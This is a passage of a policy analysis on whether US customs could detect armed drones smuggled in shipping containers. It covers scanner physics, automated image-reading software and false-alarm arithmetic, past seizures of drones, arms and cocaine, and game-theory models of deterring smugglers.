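A new law against drones in containers should not copy the 2007 law's requirement to scan cargo at foreign ports. Congress chose foreign ports because a nuclear bomb had to be found before it sailed, but scanning there required help from about 130 countries that had no duty to give it. For most drone attacks, a check on arrival would be soon enough, and it would not depend on a foreign government that might be behind the shipment.

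American ports expanded radiation detection fairly quickly, covering about 98 percent of arriving containers by April 2009 and 99.8 percent by 2014. Imaging is harder to expand because it is slower, needs more space and produces a picture that a person or software has to interpret.

CBP's experience at the land borders is therefore the better guide. About 13 million commercial vehicles entered by land in fiscal year 2024, slightly more than the number of containers that arrive by sea. CBP had ample money and no foreign ports to persuade, and it raised the share of these vehicles that it images by 11 percentage points in four years. That share should rise faster as more machines start working, and CBP expects its current orders to give it the capacity to image up to 70 percent of commercial vehicles at the Mexican border. Even so, a law passed in 2027 that required full imaging at seaports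 would probably take until well into the 2030s to carry out. Congress could avoid repeating its earlier mistakes by paying for the machines and staff and limiting how often a secretary can postpone the deadline.

The benefits would also be smaller than they looked in 2007. Even if Operation Spiderweb cost Russia the $7 billion that Ukraine claims, imaging every container on arrival would have to prevent about one such attack every ten years to pay for itself, and scanning every container abroad would have to prevent at least three. Money is a poor measure of an attack that killed many people or crippled a fleet at the start of a war, and imaging would also catch drugs and other contraband. But attackers could switch to another route, which would reduce the benefit.

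Congress would also need to choose its target carefully, because CBP could meet a target based only on the number of containers scanned with blurred images like those from the pilot. A better law would require CBP to hide mock weapons in test containers and report how many its officers find.

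## Would a scanner recognise the drones?

Imaging every container would help only if the officer checking the image recognised a weapon in it. Drones should be easier to spot than much of what smugglers hide, because they are fairly large and an attacker would need to ship a lot of them. Recognising them as weapons would be harder. Companies import drones, batteries and electric motors in bulk, so even a clear image of them may give an officer no reason to open the container.

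### How the picture forms

Most cargo scanners work like a hospital X-ray machine, but with much more energetic rays. *Detection of concealed cars in complex cargo X-ray imagery using deep learning* (Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) describes the process. A source on one side of the container sends out a thin, fan-shaped beam, and a tall column of detectors on the other side measures how much of it gets through. This produces one narrow vertical strip of the image. The container then moves forward, or the machine moves along it, and a computer joins the strips together.

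Each layer of material removes a fixed fraction of the rays that reach it. If one sheet stops half the beam, two sheets stop three quarters. The formula is I = I₀e^(−μx), where I₀ is the strength of the beam going in, I is its strength coming out, x is the thickness of the material, and μ depends on the material and the energy of the rays. Air appears bright in the image and dense objects appear dark. The image is a shadow, so objects one behind another overlap as if they were translucent.

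A single measurement gives only μ multiplied by x, so a thin, dense object can look the same as a thick, light one. Some scanners therefore use rays of two energies. The thickness is the same for both, so dividing one result by the other cancels x and leaves a ratio that depends only on the material. Software can then colour the picture by type of material.

The colours show only broad classes of material. On a mailroom scanner described in SecurityWorldMarket's *3D X-Ray chosen to help secure Lithuanian government facility*, metals appear blue and organic materials orange, which puts explosives in the same class as food. Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues (2016) explain in *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* that the method is less precise for containers than for luggage, because materials are harder to tell apart at the higher energies needed for cargo. An officer might see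 that a box of metal chairs contains something organic without being able to tell what it is.

Some machines also record backscatter, the rays that bounce back toward their source. Many of CBP's scanners combine both kinds of image, according to GAO.

Size is the other big difference from an airport. Rogers and colleagues put the volume of a 40-foot container at 67.6 cubic metres, more than a thousand times that of a cabin bag. Both papers come from a University College London group, which worked with images of up to about 2.2 million pixels, with each pixel covering roughly 6 millimetres of cargo. At that scale, a quadcopter 50 centimetres wide would be about 80 pixels across. That should be enough to make out its shape, but an officer would still have to pick it out from the container's other contents.

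### Radiation monitors, explosives tests and dogs

A radiation monitor detects only radiation that the cargo itself gives off, whereas an X-ray machine sends out its own. Conventional explosives, motors, cameras and batteries give off none that the monitor could detect.

Better monitors would not change this. The Department of Homeland Security wanted new ones mainly to reduce false alarms from harmless goods. According to GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), the replacements were more than three years late and produced more of these alarms than the old ones in tests. The department later dropped the planned second phase of the purchase.

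Other machines test for explosives directly. One type fires neutrons into the cargo and measures the gamma rays that come back, which depend on the chemical elements inside. APEC's *Annex 2 Background Information to the Questionnaire*, a 2010 document from a forum of Pacific economies, gave a price of $500,000 to $3 million per machine and a scan time of an hour or more per cargo unit. At one hour per container, checking all 33,000 containers that reach US seaports each day would take about 1,400 machines working around the clock. Newer equipment may be faster, but this test makes more sense for containers that officers already suspect.

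Dogs and hand-held tools, too, would probably be used on a container of armed drones only after the papers, a tip or the scan image had made someone suspicious. GAO found that officers at land crossings use dogs to find drugs and hidden people, and to locate whatever looked odd in an X-ray. The officers also carry chemical analysers that can identify an unknown substance as a drug or an explosive. Dogs can be trained to find explosives too, but a dog trained only on drugs will not help find a bomb.

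### A correct picture of ordinary goods

An officer looking at the X-ray of the container declared as garden furniture sees rows of identical objects, each with four arms, a motor at the end of every arm and a battery in the middle. The officer doesn't have to know what the objects are for, because they are plainly not furniture, and CBO notes that a mismatch with the manifest is enough for CBP to open the container.

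If the shipping papers declare drones, a scan showing drones would match them. A camera drone and an attack drone may be the same aircraft with different software, which an X-ray can't show. An explosive charge would be clear evidence of a weapon, but the image would show it only as a shape of a certain density, and the officer would have to realise that it didn't belong there. If the attackers planned to add explosives later, as Ukraine's agents may have done in Russia, the container might hold nothing illegal.

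Comparing the image with the declared cargo is therefore a good way to catch a false declaration, but it does little against a shipment whose papers are accurate. An accurate declaration still gives screeners more information to use, for instance if the importer has never sold drones before. The comparison also depends on how precise the papers are, because many images will match a description as broad as "household goods".

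Researchers have tried to automate the comparison for years. Jaccard and colleagues summarise two early attempts. In one, software sorted cargo images into 22 categories, such as paper or car parts, and was right 51 percent of the time. In the other, software chose among 92 customs categories and was right 31 percent of the time, though its top five guesses included the correct answer for 65 percent of the images. Both programs were far better than chance but much too unreliable to justify opening containers. Dutch Customs' *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023) reports that the service has trained algorithms on the 300 most common goods in containers.

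### Software that reads the images

*Automated detection of smuggled high-risk security threats using Deep Learning* (Jaccard, Rogers and colleagues, 2016) is old but still a useful guide to what software has to do. The University College London team looked for what it called "small metallic threats", a deliberately vague term meant to make the paper harder for criminals to find with a keyword search.

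The researchers took 100,000 X-ray images of real cargo and digitally inserted a threat into half of them, using about 700 X-rays of actual objects. They used three quarters of the images to train a neural network and the rest to test it, with no cargo image or threat appearing in both sets. The program cut each image into several hundred overlapping squares and scored every square. The highest score became the container's score, so one mistaken square was enough to cause a false alarm.

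Lowering the alarm threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless cargo. When the researchers set it to catch 90 percent of the threats, the best network wrongly flagged just under 6 percent of harmless containers, compared with 72 percent for the best of the older methods they tried.

The program took about 3.5 seconds per image, so two such computers running day and night could have kept up with American container imports. False alarms were already a much bigger problem than speed, because a 6 percent false-alarm rate would have meant about 720,000 a year, or almost 2,000 a day.

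The same group's software did much better with cars than with the smaller objects. It found a car in all 79 test images that contained one and wrongly flagged only 1 in 454 of the others. With only 79 images, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4 percent.

A shipment of drones probably falls somewhere in between. One small quadcopter is a much smaller target than a car, but a hundred would fill much of the image, and the software would have to recognise only one to raise the alarm. However, the drones would probably all look alike, so software that had not been trained to recognise that drone model might miss them all.

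The main obstacle is a shortage of training images. Customs services have millions of pictures of harmless cargo but very few of weapons. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) compared 16 sets of security X-rays, of which 15 showed baggage and one showed cargo. Between 2013 and 2017, Dutch Customs took part in a European project that built what *Automated detection* (WCO News, 2022) calls the first successful model for spotting threats in large sea containers. The partners then stopped working together, each keeping its own piece of the system, and Dutch Customs had to start again without enough images of threats.

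They have since begun exchanging X-rays with other countries, and in November 2022 seven customs administrations, including the American one, agreed to work together. Dutch Customs says that "when it's visible in the image, it can be trained into an algorithm", provided there are enough well-labelled examples. For drones, software can create those examples without images from real plots, by inserting X-rays of ordinary drones into pictures of other cargo, much as the London group did with its threats.

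### Who uses it now

India is among the countries that use such software. *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* (Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar, 2026) describes a system that Indian Customs began developing in 2022. The system identifies the goods in the X-ray image, locates individual objects, estimates the weight of the load and checks whether the cargo looks as uniform as its description implies. Officers examine the image alongside the software's results and then decide whether the container is suspicious.

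The system has helped find falsely declared goods, including firecrackers in a shipment described as miscellaneous items. Utpat and colleagues, who work for Indian Customs, also report that a higher share of the software's alerts now lead to a discovery. They don't give the figure, and it would not show how much the software misses, because a program that raised only a few alerts could be right every time and still miss most falsely declared goods.

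Lithuania uses software called DIRVA to read X-rays of trucks and railway wagons, according to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) case study. The software reads the number on the side of a wagon, finds the matching customs declaration, gives the image a risk score and draws a box around anything suspicious. Analysts previously matched papers and images by hand, with up to 30 minutes for a train of about 60 wagons, or half a minute per wagon. An analyst still decides which wagons or trucks to open.

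DIRVA took about two years to build and put into service and cost around €2.2 million, so even a small country can afford the software. When all its border posts are open, Lithuania has about 1,000 images to read a day, more than the roughly 660 seaborne containers that CBP images daily across the United States. Producing and reading 33,000 images a day would require far more scanners and staff.

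CBP has moved more slowly. In a statement of work, CBP (2025) called software that detects anomalies a key part of its trials of new scanners. That September, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that the agency had not yet put the software into use. On April 30, 2026, CBP asked companies what they could offer and admitted that scan data were growing faster than its staff could analyse them. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CBP wants software that can highlight suspicious areas, assign risk scores and check an image against the manifest, with officers still making the decisions.

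Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes* (2026) reports that CBP also asked for performance figures. CBP should test those figures itself, because makers of similar software for baggage and parcels "make great claims", according to the EU Global Threats programme (2026), but outsiders have found these hard to verify. There also seems to be no public test of how well any system, human or automated, finds armed drones in a shipping container.

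### Ten hostile containers among 12 million

Even a very good reader of scan images, whether an officer or a program, will struggle to pick out hostile containers when almost every container is harmless. Suppose that 12 million containers arrive in a year and only 10 are hostile, and that the reader catches 90 percent of the hostile containers it sees and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are assumptions to show the arithmetic, not estimates of the real threat or of CBP's performance.

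If CBP images every container, the reader catches 9 of the 10 hostile ones. It also flags 1 percent of the nearly 12 million harmless ones, which is about 120,000 false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 13,000 is real. If officers opened every flagged container by hand, they would have to unload about 330 a day nationwide and would find a weapon about once every 40 days.

If CBP images a random 5 percent of containers, false alarms fall to about 6,000 a year, or 16 a day. But the chance of catching a given hostile container falls to 4.5 percent, because it has a 5 percent chance of being imaged and a 90 percent chance of being detected if it is. Only about one alarm in 13,000 is real, as before, because random selection removes hostile and harmless containers in the same proportion. At the 2 percent that CBP actually images, the chance of catching a given hostile container would be 1.8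 percent.

Good targeting would increase the number of hostile containers caught much more than a better scanner would. If screening puts 8 of the 10 hostile containers among the 5 percent that CBP images, the reader catches 7.2 of them on average, with the same 6,000 false alarms. If screening puts only 5 there, the reader catches 4.5 on average.

| What CBP images | Hostile containers caught, out of 10 | False alarms a year | Real alarms |
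|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 9 | 120,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 5 percent, at random | 0.45 | 6,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 5 percent, including half of the hostile ones | 4.5 | 6,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 percent, including 8 of the 10 hostile ones | 7.2 | 6,000 | 1 in 830 |

The better targeting assumes that screening can pick out 8 in 10 hostile containers. CBP could then catch 80% as many weapons as it would by imaging every container, while taking only 5% as many images. This is the best argument for the present system, but nobody knows whether screening can pick out that many.

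Targeting would also help if CBP imaged every container. Officers could start with the alarms from the 5 percent of containers rated riskiest in screening. In this example, there would be about 16 of these alarms a day, and over the year they would include 7.2 of the 9 real ones. Officers could look again at the images from the year's other 114,000 alarms and open only the containers that still seemed wrong, which would give them a chance of finding the 1.8 weapons that screening had missed. Rogers and colleagues suggest also using the images to help choose which containers to inspect. That requires scanners fast enough to image all the traffic, and they cite rail scanners that can image trains moving at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

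Fewer false alarms would make full imaging much easier to manage. If software could find drones with the 1-in-454 false-alarm rate that the London group achieved for cars, 12 million images would produce about 26,000 false alarms a year, or 72 a day. Ten years of progress in image recognition make that a reasonable goal, but CBP would have to demonstrate it on real cargo at ports.

The assumption of 10 hostile containers a year also favours the reader. If there were only one, the number of false alarms would stay the same and about one alarm in 130,000 would be real. Most officers would never see an armed drone on the screen in their careers. Jaccard and colleagues warn that too many false alarms could lead staff to ignore the software altogether.

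Airports have a partial remedy in scanners that can insert a fictional weapon into the image of a real bag. This keeps screeners alert and lets supervisors measure how many of these weapons they find. In 2016 Rogers and colleagues described researchers who were adapting the technique to cargo, and suggested using computer models to add new kinds of weapon before anyone had seized a real one. CBP could use the technique to give officers regular practice with armed drones, much more cheaply than by packing mock weapons into test containers.

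## How well has inspection done against smuggled weapons and drugs?

Nobody has publicly reported finding a swarm of armed drones in a sea container. The nearest recent case is from Nigeria. *Insecurity* (Babalola, 2026) reports that customs officers there intercepted 108 "sophisticated security drones" in September 2026, along with cannabis and codeine syrup. The label suggests surveillance drones rather than weapons. The FSB says it found armed drones near Moscow in July, but they came overland, and the FSB is the only source for that account.

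The evidence therefore has to come from other cargo. Smuggled military equipment is the closest comparison to drones hidden in containers, but there have been few seizures. Customs officers find cocaine often enough to give useful statistics, although it is a much weaker comparison.

### Drones for Libya

In July 2024 Italy's Guardia di Finanza, a police force that deals with smuggling and financial crime, announced that it had found the parts of two military drones in six containers at the port of Gioia Tauro. The containers were on their way from China to Libya, which is under a United Nations arms embargo. Each drone would have weighed more than three tonnes, with a wingspan of about 20 metres.

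In this case, the system worked as customs services want it to. According to Guardia di Finanza's *Reggio Calabria* (2024), officers selected the containers because of their route and anomalies in the customs papers, which declared wind turbine parts. Customs staff X-rayed the containers, and investigators then examined the goods. The parts looked somewhat like turbine parts, but details of their construction led the investigators to identify them as fuselages and wings.

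But Binnie notes in *Italian authorities confirm seizure of UAVs destined for Libya* that the Italians also reportedly received American intelligence about the shipment. Both accounts could be true, since an officer who has heard about a suspicious ship will read its papers more carefully. Police also have good reason to publicly credit their own document checks and keep quiet about help from a foreign intelligence service. If the tip was real, it is hard to know whether the papers alone would have led to the seizure.

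### Drone parts at Aden

In August 2025, security forces in Aden, a port in southern Yemen then held by opponents of the Iranian-backed Houthis, found drone-making equipment, wireless devices and jet engines in five containers from China that had been declared as car parts. Al-Fassel (2025) reports that Aden's counterterrorism service had precise intelligence about the containers. South24 Center's *Massive Weapons Shipment Bound for Houthis Intercepted at Aden Port* (2025) instead credits routine customs inspections, and describes a ship that came through Djibouti.

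The five containers were probably a different shipment from the 58 that the authorities in Aden reported on in October after a long search. The 58 containers weighed more than 2,500 tons and had also come from Djibouti, and South24 Center (2025) says the authorities had seized them in August. The Maritime Executive's *Massive Houthi Drone Seizure Reported in Aden by Yemeni Opposition Faction* treats the two seizures as separate and says the larger one apparently began with a routine inspection, without detailed intelligence. If so, a tip led officers to the five containers, and ordinary customs work led them to the 58. The larger seizure would then be the strongest evidence here for routine inspection, though the accounts don't explain why officers searched those containers.

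Luck also played a large part. The ship from China was due to dock at Hodeidah and went to Aden only because airstrikes had damaged Hodeidah's port, according to FDD's Long War Journal's *Yemeni officials seize weapons sent to Houthis* (2025). The 58 containers had also been heading for Hodeidah, where the people who ordered the equipment controlled the port.

On October 13, Aden's customs officers intercepted another 24,000 electronic components, including flight controllers and satellite-navigation modules, as South24 Center's *Aden Customs Seize Over 24,000 Drone Components in Major Security Operation* (2025) reports. Such components have many civilian uses. Aden's officers had an obvious reason to hold them because the city is at war with a movement that builds attack drones, but officers in Rotterdam or Los Angeles would usually have no such reason.

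### Two arms ships and a bridge

Israel's navy made two of the best-known seizures of weapons in containers. In November 2009 it boarded the Francop near Cyprus and found hundreds of tonnes of rockets, shells and other munitions in 36 containers, which Israel said Iran was sending to Hezbollah in Lebanon. The ship had picked up the containers at the Egyptian port of Damietta, where nobody had stopped them. In March 2014 the navy stopped the Klos C in the Red Sea with 40 long-range rockets aboard. Israel said its intelligence services had followed those rockets for months, and by most accounts intelligence also led the navy to the Francop.

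The worst known failure was a truck bomb that exploded on October 8, 2022, on the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea. Russia's FSB said the load had left Ukraine by sea and travelled through Bulgaria, Georgia and Armenia before entering Russia as commercial freight. Ukraine's SBU later said it had carried out the attack. If the FSB has the route right, customs officers in several countries had a chance to stop the load. Footage from a checkpoint before the bridge appears to show an officer looking into the back of the truck and then letting it through. Document checks and a quick look failed to catch the bomb, but it's unclear whether imaging also failed, because public accounts don't establish whether anyone X-rayed the load.

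Intelligence led to the Francop, the Klos C and the five containers at Aden, and perhaps to Gioia Tauro. None of the official accounts attributes the first suspicion to an X-ray image. These cases count in favour of intelligence, but less than they seem to, because foreign services already watched Iran, the Houthis and the Libyan factions closely, and each deal involved a supplier, a buyer and many people in between. A small group that nobody was watching might produce no tip. The sample is also skewed, because governments like to announce seizures, while a weapon that gets through usually becomes public only if somebody uses it.

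### Counting cocaine at Antwerp

Antwerp in Belgium and Rotterdam in the Netherlands are the main container ports for cocaine entering Europe. *Seaports* (2025), a study by the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) and the World Customs Organization, counted at least 1,826 tonnes of drugs seized at EU seaports, or on the way to them, between January 2019 and June 2024. About 83 percent came from container ships. The true total is higher, because countries report voluntarily and some report few of their seizures. France, for example, reported only two.

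Antwerp's own figures are more complete. The annual tonnages below come from Belga News Agency's *Customs intercepted 44 tonnes of cocaine at port of Antwerp* (2025), and the annual seizure counts come from The Maritime Executive's *Belgium Sees Success in Fight Against Port of Antwerp's Cocaine Problem* (2025). The half-year figures come from Belgian Customs' *Halfjaarcijfers cocaïnevangsten Belgische Douane in Antwerpse haven* (2025) and *Belgische Douane* (2026).

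| Period | Cocaine seized at Antwerp | Number of seizures | Average seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 121 tonnes | 124 | 980 kg |
| 2024 | 44 tonnes | 136 | 320 kg |
| January to June 2024 | 22.3 tonnes | 62 | 360 kg |
| January to June 2025 | 16.7 tonnes | 82 | 200 kg |
| January to June 2026 | 5.4 tonnes | 28 | 190 kg |

The amount of cocaine seized depends on how much passes through the port and what share of it officers find, so figures like these don't measure how well inspectors are doing. When seizures fall by two-thirds, as they did in the first half of 2026, smugglers may be sending less, or officers may be finding a smaller share.

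Between 2023 and 2024 the weight seized fell by almost two-thirds while the number of seizures rose. Kristian Vanderwaeren, the head of Belgian customs, thought smugglers were splitting their cargo into smaller loads to spread their risk. The weight seized could therefore have fallen this much even if officers had become slightly better at finding smuggled loads.

Cocaine seizures at Antwerp fell partly because port teams overseas stopped more of the drug. In 2024 teams in South America and other source regions, many of them trained by the United Nations, stopped 81 tonnes of cocaine bound for Belgium, up from 45 tonnes the year before, according to Belga News Agency's *Over 16 tonnes of cocaine seized at port of Antwerp* (2025). That is nearly twice what officers found at Antwerp. The Maritime Executive reports a smaller rise, from 80 to 91 tonnes. Even Belga's 36-tonne rise offsets less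 than half of the 77-tonne drop at Antwerp.

A single container can also account for much of the change in seizures from one year to the next. Belgian customs seized almost 55 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024. One container of bananas from Ecuador, which officers opened on the night of December 23, held 5.7 tonnes, according to FOD Financiën's *Inbeslagname cocaïne* (2026). That is more than half of the year's increase.

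### How much gets through?

The detection rate is the amount seized divided by the total amount sent, which is unknown because nobody measures how much gets through. Antwerp's inspectors seized 55 tonnes in 2025. If they missed another 55 tonnes, they caught half of what was sent, but if they missed 500 tonnes, they caught about a tenth.

The authorities have to estimate how much cocaine they miss from evidence inland, and most of the signs are bad. PBS's *Belgium police are trying to intercept cocaine*, a 2022 television report, said that most of the drug reaches Europe anyway. Cocaine has since become easier to get. EUDA's *Cocaine* (2026) found that street prices had fallen over the past decade, while purity in 2024 was 44 percent above its 2014 level. Between 2024 and 2025, cocaine residues in wastewater rose in 48 of 85 cities and fell in 16.

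Wholesale prices also show that inspectors catch too small a share of cocaine to keep Europe short of the drug. Police and court sources around Barcelona reported €12,000 to €14,000 per kilogram, well below past levels, according to the *European Drug Trends Monitor* (2026) from GI-TOC, a research group on organised crime. If inspection had made cocaine scarce, the price should have risen. Production in South America has also grown, so the lower price doesn't prove that inspectors have become worse at finding cocaine.

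### Does more scanning help?

Belgium has invested heavily in imaging. Its customs service scanned 72,500 high-risk containers at the jointly run ports of Antwerp and Zeebrugge in 2025 and wants to reach 350,000 to 400,000 a year, according to Belgian Customs' *Douane onderschepte opnieuw meer cocaïne en zeer grote hoeveelheden marihuana* (2026). That target is higher than the roughly 240,000 images of seaborne containers that CBP takes each year in the whole United States.

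It is not yet clear what the extra images have achieved. At the 2025 rate, officers would have taken about 36,000 images in six months, and they made 82 cocaine seizures at Antwerp in the first half of that year. Even if every seizure had started with an image, that would be one seizure for about every 440 images of containers already marked as risky. Some seizures certainly started in other ways. The Brussels Times' *Customs seize massive shipment of liquid cocaine disguised as soap* (2026) reports that officers at Antwerp found liquid cocaine in a container from Colombia in August 2026 after police received information about it.

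Routine imaging also finds drugs, sometimes in amounts that are small for a loaded lorry. A month later, officers at Zeebrugge scanned a lorry during an ordinary check and found 183 kilograms of cocaine in a concealed compartment, according to The Brussels Times' *Over 180 kilograms of cocaine found in lorry at Zeebrugge port* (2026).

The Dutch figures are also hard to interpret. Customs at the port of Vlissingen hired more officers and brought in more sniffer dogs in 2025, but seizures there fell from almost 9.6 tonnes to seven. At Rotterdam they fell from 25 tonnes to 11.5, according to Dutch News' *Customs seize less cocaine but cannabis shipments surge* (2026). In the first half of 2026, while Antwerp's seizures fell sharply, the Dutch national total rose by 20 percent, to 19.3 tonnes. Dutch Customs warns in *Customs seized more cocaine and less cannabis* (2026) that it is too early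 to call the change lasting.

Dutch Customs has also commissioned a study of whether it could scan containers at Rotterdam as soon as they come ashore. Scanning on arrival would be a more useful experiment than scanning more of the containers officers already suspect, because it could find cocaine in containers that screening had passed as safe.

### The people inside the port

The average cocaine seizure at an EU seaport weighed 533 kilograms. EUDA and the World Customs Organization infer from loads of that size that criminal networks have infiltrated the ports and probably corrupted some port workers and law-enforcement officers. This inference is indirect but makes sense, since few traffickers would send that much cocaine through a port where they had no help.

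Police made 128 drug-related arrests in the port of Antwerp in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Cocaine smuggling in the Port of Antwerp*. Gangs had recruited 98 of those arrested to fetch drugs out of containers. Sixteen of those arrested were minors. In January 2026, Belga News Agency's *Belgian customs seize 55 tonnes of cocaine at Antwerp port* reported that more than 300 port employees had been suspended after failing new checks. Belga calls the checks "drug screening", and failing one does not prove that an employee helped smugglers.

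Gangs need people in the port to take the drugs out of containers before the cargo reaches its owner. In most of the cases that Belgian customs uncovers, smugglers have put the drugs into another company's legal shipment without the sender or the recipient knowing. The declaration is accurate as far as the importer knows, and the importer may have an excellent record. GAO ran into the same difficulty in its audit of trusted traders.

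The most important insider for smuggling a weapon is the official who can release a container, like the Russian customs officers the SBU says it bribed before Operation Spiderweb. Automating more of the checks and having a second officer in another city look at the same image would make this kind of corruption harder.

### Why drones are a different problem

Cocaine smugglers send many loads, so officers learn from each one they find what to look for in the next. When PBS filmed customs staff at Antwerp checking a container of timber from Uruguay, a spokeswoman showed the reporter an X-ray of an earlier timber shipment from South America that had drugs inside. Officers may have no such example for armed drones, because the first shipment to arrive might be the only one.

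Drug investigations also produce leads for later ones. Antwerp's federal police opened 91 new cases on cocaine smuggling through the port in 2024, and courts handed down 243 convictions. Each case can produce phones, witnesses and cooperative suspects, which provide some of the next year's tips. A group that planned a single attack would leave investigators far fewer leads.

Smugglers can also afford to lose cargo. A gang that loses one load in four has to recover its cost from the other three, which raises the cost of each delivered kilogram by a third. If it loses half its loads, the cost doubles. Cocaine sells in Europe for several times its price in South America, so the trade survives either way. The 5.7 tonnes in the banana container were worth roughly €70 million to €80 million at Barcelona prices, and shipments continued. An attacker who put everything into one container could not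 absorb such a loss, so a detection rate that barely affects a drug gang might still stop an attack. Splitting the drones among several containers would make the attack less vulnerable to a single seizure, much as Spiderweb could survive the loss of a truck.

Drones keep their shape, so they are harder to hide from inspectors than cocaine, which smugglers can dissolve or chemically bind into other materials. EUDA suggests that these methods may be one reason seizures fell in 2024.

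Customs services could find out how much cocaine they miss by searching some containers chosen at random. If one container in 2,000 from South America carried cocaine, a random sample of 20,000 would include about ten that did. Comparing that rate with the results of ordinary targeting would give a reasonable estimate of what targeting overlooks. The method would not work for armed drones. If none of the 12 million containers that reach the United States in a year carried them, or only one did, a random sample would almost certainly include no armed drones, however good the inspectors were.

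## Would more inspection deter an attacker, or only divert one?

Seizure records cannot show whether inspection deters attackers, because customs officers would find no armed drones whether inspection had frightened attackers away or nobody had planned to send one. Researchers have therefore studied deterrence with models, mostly about nuclear weapons. In these models, a government decides how much to inspect, and a smuggler then decides whether an attempt is worth the risk.

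### When the risk becomes too high

Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, discovery would mean a loss of L, and the chance of discovery is d. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − d, so an attempt is worth (1 − d)V − dL on average. This is negative when d exceeds V/(V + L), so a rational attacker gives up above that threshold.

| Cost of discovery, compared with the value of success | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
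|---|---|
| One-ninth as large | 90 percent |
| One-quarter as large | 80 percent |
| Equal | 50 percent |
| Nine times as large | 10 percent |
| 99 times as large | 1 percent |

V and L can include more than money. V might be the value of destroying an enemy's bombers on the first day of a war, and L includes lost drones, arrested agents and any retaliation by the victim. The attacker acts on their own estimate of d, which may be badly wrong, since even CBP doesn't know the true figure.

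Deterrence also requires the chance of discovery, d, to reach the attacker's threshold. Raising d from 2 to 20 percent would catch ten times as many weapons, but an attacker with a threshold of 50 percent would still try. A government can also deter an attacker by increasing L, the attacker's loss if discovered. If L rises from equal to V to nine times V, the threshold falls from 50 to 10 percent.

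### What retaliation adds

*Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (Bier and Haphuriwat, 2011) uses a game of this kind to work out how many containers a country must inspect. The government tries to limit both damage and inspection costs with one policy that covers nuclear bombs, dirty bombs and assault rifles. It announces in advance how much it will inspect and how it will retaliate, and the attackers believe it. Under these conditions, inspecting only some of the containers can be enough.

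The CORE project's reviewer criticizes *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* for giving no numerical estimates of detection rates or the cost of retaliation. The reviewer also doubts that criminals can weigh that cost, since no police force publishes it. That doubt is reasonable for smugglers, but a government planning an attack would at least try to estimate the retaliation.

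Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011), in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, put numbers into a similar model. They concluded that a government would probably have to inspect every container unless it could credibly threaten severe retaliation, in which case partial inspection might be enough. They think the diplomatic stance on retaliation matters at least as much as the percentage of containers inspected.

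*Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) gives $3 trillion as the best estimate of both the damage and the value of success to the smuggler. Its best estimate for the cost of obtaining and smuggling the bomb is $500 million to $1 billion. In the model, retaliation costs the smuggler $2.98 trillion after a successful attack and either nothing or $50 billion after a failed one.

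If R is the cost of retaliation after a successful attack and C is the cost of the attempt, the threshold becomes (V − R − C)/(V − R + L). With C at $1 billion and L at $50 billion, the threshold is 27 percent. Without retaliation after a successful attack, it is 98 percent. If the government would retaliate for a success but not for a failed attempt, it is 95 percent, so the threat of retaliation has to cover both.

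The exact percentages are unreliable because the value of success and the cost of retaliation (R) almost cancel out, so a small change in either changes the result greatly. Cutting R from $2.98 trillion to $2.9 trillion raises the threshold from 27 to 66 percent, and raising it to $3 trillion makes inspection unnecessary. The published range for R is $500 billion to $10 trillion.

Shan and Zhuang add a step in which the government decides, after a smuggling attempt, whether to carry out its threat to retaliate. It weighs the cost of retaliation against the damage to its reputation if it does nothing. A smuggler who expects it to back down will ignore the threat. In their worked examples, a government that would not retaliate after a successful attack has to inspect every container.

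A threat to retaliate would be harder to make credible for a drone attack. Few people doubt that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear explosion in one of its cities, but its response would be much harder to predict if drones burned a dozen aircraft and the culprit was disputed.

### Eleven layers, and a guess at the bottom

*Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers* (Wein, Wilkins and colleagues, 2006) works out how a government could raise the chance of finding nuclear material in a container. Its model has eleven layers. Three come before the container enters the foreign port: the trusted-trader programme, the container's seal and CBP's targeting software. The other eight are two radiation tests, imaging and a hand search, each counted once at the foreign port and once at the American port.

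The government first chooses which containers to test, how sensitive to make each test and how many people to hire. The smuggler then looks for the weakest point. The government must stay within its budget and limit delays. At most 1 percent of containers may spend more than six hours in testing abroad, and at most 5 percent may spend more than four hours in testing in the United States.

Wein and colleagues put the chance of detecting a shielded nuclear weapon under the policy of the time at around 10 percent. That figure comes mostly from two assumptions, that a seal exposes tampering 5 percent of the time and that the software flags a dangerous container 5 percent of the time. Since inspectors tested only containers flagged by one or the other, the chance of detection could be no higher than 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75 percent. Wein and colleagues admit that they chose these inputs "somewhat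 arbitrarily", though they tried to err on the generous side.

The model is more useful for estimating what better screening would require. Reaching 90 percent meant testing containers that the software had rated low-risk and opening those that the scanners could not read. This would cost about $2 billion a year at American ports or $11 billion at foreign ones. Screening for armed drones would need a different mix of layers, because four of the model's eleven are radiation tests.

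Wein and colleagues also suggest that an 80 percent chance of detection "would likely suffice as a deterrent", but they don't derive the figure. By the formula above, it would deter anyone who values success at less than four times the loss from being discovered.

All these models assume an attacker who is ready to act. *Evaluating the Viability of 100 Per Cent Container Inspection at America's Ports* (2005) instead examines how likely an attack must be to justify the cost of full scanning, and finds that either the likelihood or the damage must be quite high. The likelihood of a drone attack is unknown.

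### How much delay trade can bear

A government can't keep raising the chance of discovery, because containers would miss their ships. Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2011), in *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports*, measured this limit by adding simulated inspections to a month of records from two large foreign terminals, covering more than 900,000 containers. They counted a container as delayed if its simulated inspection finished after its actual loading time.

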